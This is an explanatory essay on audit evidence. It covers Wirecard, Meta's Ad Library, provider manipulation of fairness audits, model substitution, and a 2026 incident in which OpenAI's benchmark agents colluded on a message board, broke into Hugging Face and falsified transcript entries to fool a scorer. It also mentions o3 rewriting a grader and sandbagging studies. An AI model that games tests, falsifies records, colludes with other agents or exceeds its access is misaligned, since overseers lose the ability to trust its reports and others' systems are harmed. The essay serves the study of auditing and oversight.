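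The regulator's announcement did not say which audit steps had broken the rules. Going Concern's *German Investigator Can Confidently Prove EY Was Unbelievably Bad At Auditing Wirecard* reports that an unnamed person familiar with the parliamentary team's main report, which was still secret, told reporters that EY had relied on the company's own statements rather than evidence from neutral parties such as banks. EY said in 2020 that even very thorough audits might miss an elaborate fraud involving several parties. That is a fair point about fraud in general, but EY would not have needed to detect a forgery if it had asked OCBC directly.

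### The rules on doubtful documents

Most countries base their audits on the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). ISA 500 requires auditors to consider whether their evidence is relevant and reliable. ISA 505 requires them to keep control of external confirmations and to seek more evidence if they doubt a reply. If the client refuses to let the auditors contact someone, the auditors must ask why and consider whether the refusal suggests fraud.

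ISA 240, the auditing standard on fraud, lets auditors accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. If something suggests that a document may not be authentic, or that someone has changed its terms without telling them, they must investigate. They might contact the supposed author directly or hire an expert to examine the document. The standards have long said that auditors are not trained as experts in authentication and are not expected to be.

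This limit is reasonable, because an auditor who had to test every invoice for forgery would never finish. But a good forgery may raise no suspicion, and so trigger no duty to investigate. External confirmation helps because the bank's records will contradict a false balance however convincing the forged document looks.

A revised ISA 240, which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, keeps the duty to investigate doubtful documents. In its draft, the international standards board proposed deleting the sentence about accepting documents as genuine, because that sentence might make auditors less sceptical.

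The American rules changed earlier, for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The PCAOB requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties or to look directly at records kept by a knowledgeable outside source, for example by viewing the account on the bank's secure website. Letters from a trustee like Wirecard's might still appear to meet this rule, so auditors also have to consider whether the person confirming has a reason to mislead. If they can't find a reliable person to confirm the cash, they must use other procedures.

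For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, American auditors must also evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outsiders and passed on to its auditors, such as a bank statement. This includes checking whether the company could have changed it.

### Confirming a developer's computing use

AI auditors could use the same method to check how much computing a developer has used. Critics such as Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, object to financial audit as a model for AI, but the method can be useful no matter who pays the auditor.

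Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model on 10,000 rented chips for 75 days, which makes 18 million chip-hours. A rule requires extra safety tests for any model trained with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The auditor can estimate the number of operations as

chip-hours × 3,600 × operations per second at full speed × share of full speed achieved.

If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and the developer says it achieved 40% of this speed, the run took about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold.

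To check the hours, the auditor asks the developer to authorise its cloud provider to answer her. She looks up the address of the provider's billing records office herself instead of getting it from the developer. She then sends the office a blank form for listing every account the developer controls, with the chip types and hours used on each, and the office replies directly to her. A screenshot of the provider's website sent by the developer would be no better as evidence than the scans KPMG received.

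Suppose the provider replies that the developer used 24 million chip-hours. At 40% of full speed, that is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. There may be an innocent explanation. The developer may have used the extra 6 million hours to serve customers, or paid for reserved chips that sat idle. Or its chips may have run at only 30% of full speed, in which case 24 million hours would give about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The provider can confirm how long the developer had the chips but may not know what they were used for, so the auditor would still need training records.

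A matching reply would not prove that the declaration was complete either. The developer might have rented chips from a second provider, perhaps through a subsidiary. The auditor should write to other large providers, including some the developer did not name. She could also ask the developer's bank for a list of payments and check it for cloud companies. Even so, confirmation takes relatively little effort and helps auditors rely less on a company's statements, a near-term goal that Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits of the most advanced developers.

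The method fails if the developer owns the data centre. Google trains models in its own, so the operator's confirmation would be another statement from the audited party. An electricity supplier could confirm the site's total consumption, but this is a crude check. If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, the extra 6 million chip-hours would take 8.4 gigawatt-hours, which is less than a 500-megawatt data centre uses in a day at full power. The auditor would probably need to measure activity inside the building or examine records that the developer could not have altered.

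A provider that has invested in the developer poses a less extreme problem. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and supplies it with computing, and Amazon and Google have done the same for Anthropic. An investor may lose money if an audit delays a model, so it has some reason to confirm a false figure. A large provider is still a better source than Wirecard's trustee, because it keeps detailed billing records, its own auditors check its revenue, and a false reply might require several employees to cooperate.

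If a provider that has invested in the developer reports more computing than the developer declared, the auditor should treat the reply as strong evidence, because the provider has a financial reason not to report it. If the reply agrees with the developer's declaration, the auditor should compare it with invoices and bank payments before relying on it.

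## Answers prepared for the auditor: Meta's advertisement library and manipulated model outputs

Auditors can avoid some of the problems with documents by testing a company's systems themselves, for example by searching its public database or by sending test cases to its AI model and recording the outputs. But the company still produces every result, and if it can guess what the auditors will search for or test, it can prepare in advance.

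### Searches for scam advertisements in Japan

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a public Ad Library where anyone can search its advertisements by keyword. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using the library as a simple test of how well Meta dealt with scams, according to internal documents that Reuters described in December 2025 (reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*).

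Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. It had estimated that doing so everywhere would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Staff therefore identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads in Meta's ad library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted fraudulent-looking ads from both the library and Meta's platforms. According to a memo, they found fewer than 100 such ads in the last week of the effort and none in its last four days. A prominent legislator remarked that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule, though the documents do not prove that the clean search results were the reason.

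Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) say in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that Meta monitored the regulators' own search terms. Reuters was more cautious, reporting that the terms came from users of the library in Japan generally. Meta's aim of hiding problem ads from regulators is better documented than any tracking of their searches. Its staff wrote that they wanted to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and they later built lists of keywords that regulators in other countries might search for.

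Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that removing scam ads was not misleading. He said that Meta's teams check the library regularly because fewer scam ads there mean fewer on the platform, and that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year.

Suppose there are 10,000 scam ads and 500 of them contain the popular search terms. Deleting those 500 stops them from cheating anyone else, as Stone says, but it removes only 5% of the scams. Searches for the popular terms then find no scam ads at all. These results are authentic but no longer represent the platform, so deleting the ads this way is a form of staging.

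Meta also changed the library so that its systems rechecked ads whenever they appeared in a new search. This probably removes more scams, but it means a regulator who repeats a search to confirm a finding may see fewer scams the second time. She should save the first result, vary her search terms and compare what she finds with victims' reports to the police.

A Reuters reporter tried a different test in November 2025 by buying ads that asked people whether they wanted a 10% weekly return. He bought them through agencies that resold access to protected accounts held by Meta's Chinese partners, and the ads reached more than 20,000 people. He found that Meta's systems often stopped flagged ads immediately when the advertiser didn't use such an agency. His test is good evidence of a weakness in the protected accounts, but it can't show how common scam ads are.

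Japan still relies on voluntary measures. In August 2026 seven ministries and agencies asked Meta and four other companies to do more about ads that impersonate celebrities, according to the Digital Agency's *Implementation of a joint request from seven ministries and agencies* (2026). MLex's *Japan asks Google, Meta, TikTok, others to tighten anti-fraud measures* (2026) reports that the government also asked for stronger identity checks and for the number of fraudulent ads removed. That number will be hard to interpret, because a high count could mean either strict enforcement or many scams.

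### Faulty research data from Facebook

Facebook has also given researchers misleading data with little sign that it planned to deceive them. Through a consortium called Social Science One, it gave academics data on the links people shared and clicked. In September 2021 it admitted that the American data left out everyone with no detectable political leaning, roughly half of its US users. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) credits the discovery to Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, who compared the data with a report Facebook had published. Facebook called the fault a technical error, though Feinberg reported in The Independent that one researcher suspected it was deliberate.

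The direction of the error suggests that it was accidental. *Addendum to: Research note* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier analysis with the corrected data, and the estimated share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 fell from 10% to 7%. The error had therefore made Facebook look worse than it was, and a company that wanted to deceive researchers would more likely have made itself look better.

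The corrected figure was still almost three times the 2.5% in a representative sample from the research firm Nielsen. The dataset included only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times, and fake news was more likely to pass that threshold. The researchers knew about this selection and could measure its effect with the outside sample, but they could not account for the missing users until someone noticed the omission.

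The other case concerns an experiment during the 2020 American election. From 24 September to 23 December, researchers gave some Facebook users a chronological feed and compared it with the usual feed, which an algorithm ranks. They reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed. The published paper did not mention that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed around the election. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in that period.

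If the emergency changes caused all of that fall, applied throughout the experiment and affected only the ranked feed, the normal ranked feed would have had about 22% less untrustworthy content than the other feed (1 − 0.591/0.76). This estimate is too rough to use as a correction because the two studies measured untrustworthy content differently, their periods only partly overlapped, and a surge of false election stories may have hidden some of the effect.

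The emergency changes were clearly meant to slow false claims of voter fraud, a purpose unrelated to the experiment. Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions at the time, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, and the researchers stand by their results. But outsiders still can't tell which changes were active on which days. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, says a leaked congressional memo he helped write describes only 12 of the 63 changes. Meta withdrew some of those 12 in late November or early December, before the experiment ended.

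An auditor can decide what the data support without first settling Meta's motive. Whether or not Meta meant to influence the experiment, it is weak evidence about Facebook's normal feed. Motive matters more when a regulator is considering a penalty, or when the auditor is deciding how closely to check the company's next dataset. In either case, she needs a dated list of the changes the company made to the system during her study. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, although the researchers had registered their plan in advance.

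### How few answers a provider has to change

Godinot and colleagues calculate how much the provider of an AI model that makes yes-or-no decisions must lie to pass an audit. Their auditor tests whether the model treats two groups alike, using the *demographic parity gap*, the rate of favourable decisions in one group minus the rate in the other. The provider fails if the size of the gap exceeds the audit's tolerance.

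Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans. The auditor sends the model 400 applications, half from men and half from women, and it approves 60 of the men and 48 of the women. The approval rates are 30% and 24%, so the gap is 0.06. If the tolerance is 0.05, the bank should fail the audit.

Changing one answer in a group of 200 moves that group's approval rate by 1/200, or 0.005. A change in a smaller group moves the rate further, so the fastest way to close the gap is to change answers in the smaller group. The provider therefore needs at least

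(gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

changes, rounded up to a whole number. For the bank this is 0.01 × 200, or two. It can report two of the approved men as refused, which leaves 58 approvals and a gap of exactly 0.05. It passes after altering 0.5% of its answers, and its real customers get the same decisions as before. If one group had only 40 of the 400 applications, a single change would move the gap by 0.025.

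The bank can do this without retraining its model, by adding a small program that recognises the auditor's applications and overrides a few of the answers.

### Questions with known answers

To catch such changes, the auditor can mix in questions whose true answers she already knows. Suppose the provider alters m of n answers, and the auditor has k known-answer questions. Let q be the chance that the provider fails to recognise one of these questions for what it is. Each question then exposes an alteration with probability qm/n, and the chance that at least one does so is

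1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

If an auditor asks 400 questions and already knows 20 of the answers, a provider that recognises none of those 20 (q = 1) has about a 9.5% chance of being caught if it changes two answers and about an 88% chance if it changes forty. If the provider recognises half of the 20, its chance of being caught after changing forty answers drops to 64%.

The auditor needs many more known answers to detect manipulation when there are only two changes. The formula treats the checks as independent, but if she never uses the same question twice, she needs known answers to about 274 of the 400 questions for a 90% chance of catching at least one change, and with that many she hardly needs the provider's answers.

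She also needs the right kind of correct answers to compare the provider's answers against. Godinot and colleagues suggest that she could pay people to label the questions or ask the provider's public service the same questions. The second method seems much better, because she wants to know whether the provider gives her the same answers it gives its customers, and she can learn this by asking as a customer. Human labels give the correct decision, but an honest provider with an inaccurate model will often disagree with them. One of the models in Godinot and colleagues' experiments was right only 66% of the time.

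### Hiding the real questions

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that makes it harder for the provider to know which answers to change. The auditor and the provider agree on a large *candidate set* of questions. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a *digest*, a short code computed from the whole table of answers, so that it can't change the table later without being caught. The auditor secretly picks a random part of the candidate set as her real audit and looks up only those answers.

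She does this by *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for reading one entry in a database without showing the database's owner which one. Her request is an encrypted list with a one at the position she wants and zeros elsewhere. The provider multiplies the encrypted list by its table and returns the result, which only she can decrypt. The method is practical, since one lookup in an eight-gibibyte table took under four seconds. It also protects the provider's business secrets, because she sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit.

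The main theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for a dishonest provider to pass with probability at least 1 − δ:

(gap − tolerance + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min.

Here n_min is the size of the smaller group in the real audit, and N_min is its size in the candidate set. The square root is a safety margin, which the provider needs because it can't predict which questions the auditor will draw. If the candidate set has 2,000 questions and the auditor draws 400, both split evenly, the margin for a 95% chance of passing is about 0.21. Hiding 0.01 then takes about 220 changes instead of two.

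That comparison makes the protocol look slightly stronger than it is. The theorem shows that 220 changes are enough, but not that a provider making fewer will fail. It also requires the provider to bring the gap below the tolerance by the full margin. With a tolerance of 0.05, the gap would have to be less than zero, which is impossible, so the theorem can't guarantee the bank a 95% chance of passing however many answers the bank changes. The margin would shrink to 0.05 only if the auditor sampled about 3,500 people from each group.

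A direct calculation shows more about what the bank would gain by cheating. The table gives the results if the gap in the candidate set is 0.06 and the auditor has 20 known-answer questions that the bank can't recognise. The first row is the ordinary audit, in which the bank knows all 400 questions.

| Answers changed | Chance of passing the fairness test | Chance that a known answer exposes it | Chance of passing unexposed |
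|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 400, questions known | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| None of 2,000, questions hidden | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| 10 of 2,000, questions hidden | 52% | 10% | 47% |
| 30 of 2,000, questions hidden | 70% | 26% | 52% |
| 60 of 2,000, questions hidden | 83% | 46% | 45% |

Hiding the questions removes most of the benefit of cheating. The bank's best chance of passing by cheating falls from 90% to about half, which is not much better than its chance of passing honestly with a lucky sample. But the table also shows that 400 questions are too few for this test, because an unfair bank passes 42% of the time without lying and a bank with no gap would fail about 17% of the time. Only a larger audit would fix these error rates.

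Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to data on credit card customers, criminal defendants and social media posts, in seven combinations of dataset and group. Hidden questions roughly doubled the chance of detection. For race in the data on defendants, they would raise the chance of catching the provider with 20 known answers from 37% to 60%. For language in the social media posts, the chance would be only 2.8% even with 50 known answers, up from 1.5%, because the original gap was tiny and one group was only about 8% of the set.

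Part of the doubling comes from their assumption that the provider in an ordinary audit would hide half of its gap. But in all seven cases, the published figures imply a safety margin larger than the tolerance, so the provider facing hidden questions had to erase the whole gap, which takes about twice the share of altered answers. A provider willing to accept a lower chance of passing could change fewer answers and be harder to catch.

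The protocol also does not stop a provider from altering answers across the whole candidate set, and if that set does not resemble real customers, the result may not apply to them. The provider could also answer all the candidate questions with a fairer model and keep using the old one for customers. The digest would still be valid, since it fixes the answers in the table but not the model that produced them. An auditor could detect this by comparing the table with known answers obtained through the public service, if the two models disagree often enough.

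In principle, the auditor could instead encrypt her questions and have the provider run a committed model on them without seeing them. Godinot and colleagues think this is still too slow and restrictive for most audits. They also describe 2025 work by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues showing that an auditor can detect manipulation by using what she already knows about the true answers, as long as the provider does not know exactly what she knows.

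### Which model is answering?

*Model substitution* means serving a different model from the one the provider names. A company might substitute a smaller or compressed model to save money, or show auditors a safer model than the one the public gets. The auditor usually sees only the text returned through an *application programming interface* (API), the connection other software uses to reach the model.

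Language models often choose their words partly at random, so two different answers to the same question do not prove a substitution. Researchers therefore compare many answers with those of a reference copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) did this for commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. It found that 11 of 31 services produced a measurably different range of answers from the published weights. Compression or a software fault can also cause such a difference, so the result does not prove fraud.

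A provider can make the comparison harder by substituting another model for only some requests. Suppose the genuine model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and the substitute does so 50% of the time. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about 190 answers for an 80% chance of detecting a complete substitution. If the provider sends only one request in five to the substitute, the difference shrinks from ten percentage points to two, and the auditor needs about 4,700 answers.

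Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several methods of detecting model substitution against compressed models, random mixing of models and providers that recognise benchmark questions. Methods that used only the answers' text had trouble detecting subtle substitutions. Methods that used the probabilities the model gave to each word did better, but many providers do not disclose those probabilities. The paper also discusses hardware that attests which model it ran.

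Also in 2025, Zhu and colleagues' *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposed a test that looks more like ordinary use. The auditor asks the service each question once and asks her own copy of the model the same question many times. She scores all the answers by how typical they are of the genuine model and notes where the service's answer ranks among her copy's answers. If the models are the same, every rank should be about equally common over many questions. A concentration of ranks at one end suggests a different model. Because she never has to repeat a question to the service, the provider is less likely to spot the test and switch back to the genuine model.

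These methods need a reference copy, which outsiders do not have for the leading closed models. Auditors who work inside a developer may be able to get one. OpenAI's embedded assessors, for example, can have access to saved versions of its models. They could put the same questions to a saved version and to the public service, where they would use accounts that the company does not know are theirs. The developer would have to disclose the filters and standing instructions it adds to the public version, because these also change the answers. A match would be good evidence that the tested model was serving those accounts at the time. The developer could replace it the next day, however, so the auditor would have to repeat the comparison without warning.

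## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: investigators working from the developer's records

An auditor who has a saved copy of a model can question it again if a record looks doubtful. Three outside researchers who worked at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 could not do this with the main model they were investigating, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. They had to reconstruct its behaviour from records OpenAI gave them, and the AI agents that produced those records had falsified some entries.

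The incident began in early July, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in a shared software repository, where about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and, as Fortune (2026) reported, disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI said later that month that the agents were its own. Most of these details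 come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which attributes about 95% of the agents to an unreleased research model and about 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What OpenAI and the investigators agreed

Two of the researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and was under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days at its offices over three visits.

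OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. The question is sensible, but OpenAI had an interest in it because a yes would shift some of the blame to the benchmark. METR answered that the impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating.

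The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. According to The Decoder, METR had recently asked for much more, wanting outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. The Decoder also reported that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

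METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. Its researchers could not search OpenAI's systems and could only request data. OpenAI granted several of their requests. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of them in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

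Redaction of this kind does less damage than withholding records. The investigators had already seen the material when they reached their conclusions, and they could object in public if OpenAI cut something important. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. METR admits that some of its decisions during drafting and redaction were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, though it stands by its substantive conclusions.

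### How the collection of transcripts grew

The main evidence was a set of *transcripts*. Each records one agent's run, including the commands it issued, the results it received and its *chain of thought*, which is the text a model writes as it works through a problem. The investigators also had a copy of the message board.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | What the investigators could say about coverage |
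|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | By searching for signs of steps in the intrusion | Very little, because they had too little time and didn't know how OpenAI had built the set |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | The same search | The set seemed to hold a minority of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | 1,196, partly overlapping with the first set | By taking every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July by the two models that mentioned the message board in a particular form | The set held the great majority of the activity on the board |

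On the second visit, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the agent that wrote them. OpenAI later searched more carefully and traced six. With so few messages, six out of fifteen is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 16% to 68%. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them, which narrows the range to roughly 20–30%. Because the search missed some matches, OpenAI estimated that the set held around 30% of the activity.

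The first transcripts OpenAI supplied were selective, but nothing suggests that it chose them to mislead anyone. Its staff searched for things like mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems, which is a quick way to find agents that broke in. Such a search can miss agents that organised others, built tools or ran experiments that the attackers used. An investigator who had only those transcripts could have described each one correctly and still misjudged how the group worked.

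Another advantage of the simple search used for the third set is that anyone can understand its rule, "every run that mentions the board", and ask what it leaves out. With the larger set, the investigators could see which agents had written and read which messages, and work out how the big joint projects developed. They also learned on the third visit that some agents had falsified their own records, partly by studying an earlier search more closely.

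On 3 August METR described a broader set of data it would like, but said it would go ahead without it if the report could explain the gaps. OpenAI chose this option, saying that the full data would take much longer to assemble. After reading a second draft, which warned that important events might be missing, OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them most of what they wanted. METR had no legal power over OpenAI, but it could decline to express confidence. A company that hopes to benefit from an outside report has a reason to fix gaps in the evidence that would otherwise be disclosed in it.

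### Tracing a hundred messages

After METR received the larger set, it used the message board to test whether the transcripts were complete, much as a financial auditor starts from a source outside the books. It randomly sampled 100 messages sent between 7 and 13 July, excluding files, and had an AI system search every transcript for the point where an agent wrote each one.

The search found the exact action behind each of 93 messages. For another six, it found an agent that had probably written the message but not the action, usually because the transcript stopped too early or had lost a section when the agent's computing environment was reset. One message remained untraced. METR concluded that agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. A separate estimate suggested that resets had erased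 3–4% of the agents' activity, which fits these results.

The shares found in a sample of 100 may differ from the true shares by chance. If investigators find the agent in 99 cases, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 94.6% to nearly 100%, so "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. For the 93 exact actions, the interval runs from about 86% to 97%.

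The test is also better evidence about the board than about the attack. OpenAI picked the 1,196 transcripts because they mentioned the board, and METR checked them against messages from the board. If an agent attacked Hugging Face without ever visiting the board, it could be missing from both, and the test would not reveal the gap. The investigators found agents exchanging files in other places, but their searches suggested that this was a small minority of the communication.

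OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the board, so the two records corroborate each other less than records from separate organisations would. Deleting an awkward transcript would still have been risky, because OpenAI would also have had to remove that agent's messages from the board and find the replies and assignments in which other agents named it. The researchers noticed no sign of redaction in the transcripts, and OpenAI assured them there was none.

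The agents themselves might have changed the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. According to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran the repository by 19 July. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. It thought significant changes were unlikely, since the agents had little to gain from them, but could not rule them out.

The investigators repaired one gap in the evidence. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them in the time available. METR looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for example in a website's response, and estimated the times in between. It tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and predicting each from its neighbours. Half of the predictions were within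 about 12 seconds, but the worst error was about nine hours. The test also makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster together. METR then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions and found that its own estimates were right to within a few minutes.

### Records the agents had falsified

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained entries that an agent had falsified to show a command or result different from the real one. The transcripts were genuine OpenAI records, and there is no evidence that any employee altered them, but these entries were already false when they were recorded. A system such as *AuditWeave*, which exposes changes made after recording, would not have caught them.

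The agents wanted to fool the benchmark's scorer. They had found a way to work out the answers to their tasks without breaking into the target programs, and they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got the answers. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering, and about 50% did under a looser definition. In the cases METR saw, their written reasoning about tampering was always about the automated scorer, never about deceiving people. A false entry would still mislead an investigator who relied on it.

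METR gives several reasons to think that the agents did not falsify much more than this. All the successful cases it found were small, obvious tests. Going from these to tampering that left no trace would be a large step, and METR would expect to have seen intermediate attempts if agents had managed it. It saw no messages on the board announcing such a success, though it did not search thoroughly. The agents' method could not remove earlier entries, and setting it up left visible traces in the transcript. Some agents did delete or edit local copies of logs, but OpenAI's own transcripts came from a different system.

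The argument from missing middle cases is fairly persuasive because the agents shared each improvement on the board, and others copied and tested it. A more powerful version would probably have left a trail of tests too. The argument would be much weaker for a single capable agent working in secret.

The chains of thought also helped, because an agent that falsified a result usually wrote about what it was doing, so the same transcript showed that the result was false. METR looked for agents manipulating their reasoning to fool the scorer and found no evidence of it. Future investigators cannot count on agents reasoning this openly, because an agent that expected people to read its reasoning might be more careful about what it wrote.

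METR still could not exclude larger falsification. The most successful tampering would be invisible in the transcript. Many transcripts also had missing sections, and the AI systems that searched for tampering missed some cases the researchers knew about. Agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July, outside the dates under investigation, and might then have been able to alter records they could not reach before.

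### Reading the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol

The investigators had most of the transcripts for only two days. Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). If the average was 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work, to read 1,300 of them.

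They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had also run about 5% of the attackers. These analysis agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, picked out examples and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but much of the material was hard to understand without its context. OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied the evidence, the model and the computing power. It raised the researchers' usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million and switched off safety filters that had obstructed the work.

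The model used for the analysis was not very good at it. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to accept the attackers' view of events, and Wijk called its analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

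In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board". Semafor noted that this board was the forum where the agents were plotting the attack. Because both analysis agents ran on the same model and shared the same weakness, the second opinion added almost nothing.

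Misplaced sympathy can bias an investigation even if nobody lies. METR worried that the account it received was too charitable about the agents' deceptions or made their coordination look too impressive. It did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have caught a lie. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the researchers' warning that relying on AI for the analysis could weaken the investigation.

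The dependence matters more for some findings than for others. If an analysis agent claims that a particular agent wrote a particular message, a person can look up the passage, and the researchers could check a few striking examples this way. A claim that something almost never happened is much harder to check, because the evidence against it would be in passages that nobody showed the researchers. METR's finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is such a claim, and METR says that its searches could have missed stronger examples.

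### How reliably AI systems audit agents' logs

METR could describe its readers' mistakes but not how often they made them. Hall and Thompson (2026) took up this question in October in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, using logs from AI agents performing METR's test tasks. Human reviewers had already labelled the misbehaviour in some of these logs, so Hall and Thompson could compare each AI auditor's verdict with a human one. METR had run a similar test in 2025, and Hall and Thompson repeated it with two of the original auditors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

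They looked at two kinds of misbehaviour. *Reward hacking* means cheating to get a good score. For example, when OpenAI's o3 model was asked to solve a programming problem, it changed the function that marked its work so that every answer would pass. *Sandbagging* means deliberately doing badly to hide an ability. Researchers produced most of the sandbagging examples by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing any mention of the instruction from its reasoning.

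An AI auditor can catch more misbehaviour if it is allowed to raise more false alarms. The best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging when they wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent logs. How far an alarm can be trusted also depends on how common misbehaviour is. The table applies the sandbagging figures to 10,000 logs.

| Share of logs with sandbagging | Real cases | Cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
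|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

METR ran into this problem on a small scale. Its search for agents that had thought of alerting a human returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real. People can easily read ten passages, but not the hundreds of thousands of alarms a large company's agents might set off.

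Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not suitable where an auditor has to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second conclusion needs some care when misbehaviour is rare. With the same figures, an auditor can estimate the share of bad logs as

(share flagged − 0.05) / 0.75.

If 1% of logs are bad, the auditor flags 5.75% and the formula correctly gives 1%. But if the false alarm rate is 6% in a new set of logs, the auditor flags about 6.7% and the formula gives 2.3%, more than twice the true share of bad logs. Someone would have to read a random sample of the new logs to measure the false alarm rate again.

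Having a rival company's model read the transcripts would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but it may not always work. When Hall and Thompson tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, both models refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have got them to do it. They have only started to study whether models judge others from the same company more leniently.

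The study tested an easier task than the one METR's readers faced. Its auditors received a fixed set of logs that humans had already judged. The investigators at OpenAI had to notice that most of the relevant transcripts were missing and that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts they did have. A high score at labelling logs does not show that a model would have noticed either problem.

### Hugging Face's own record of the attack

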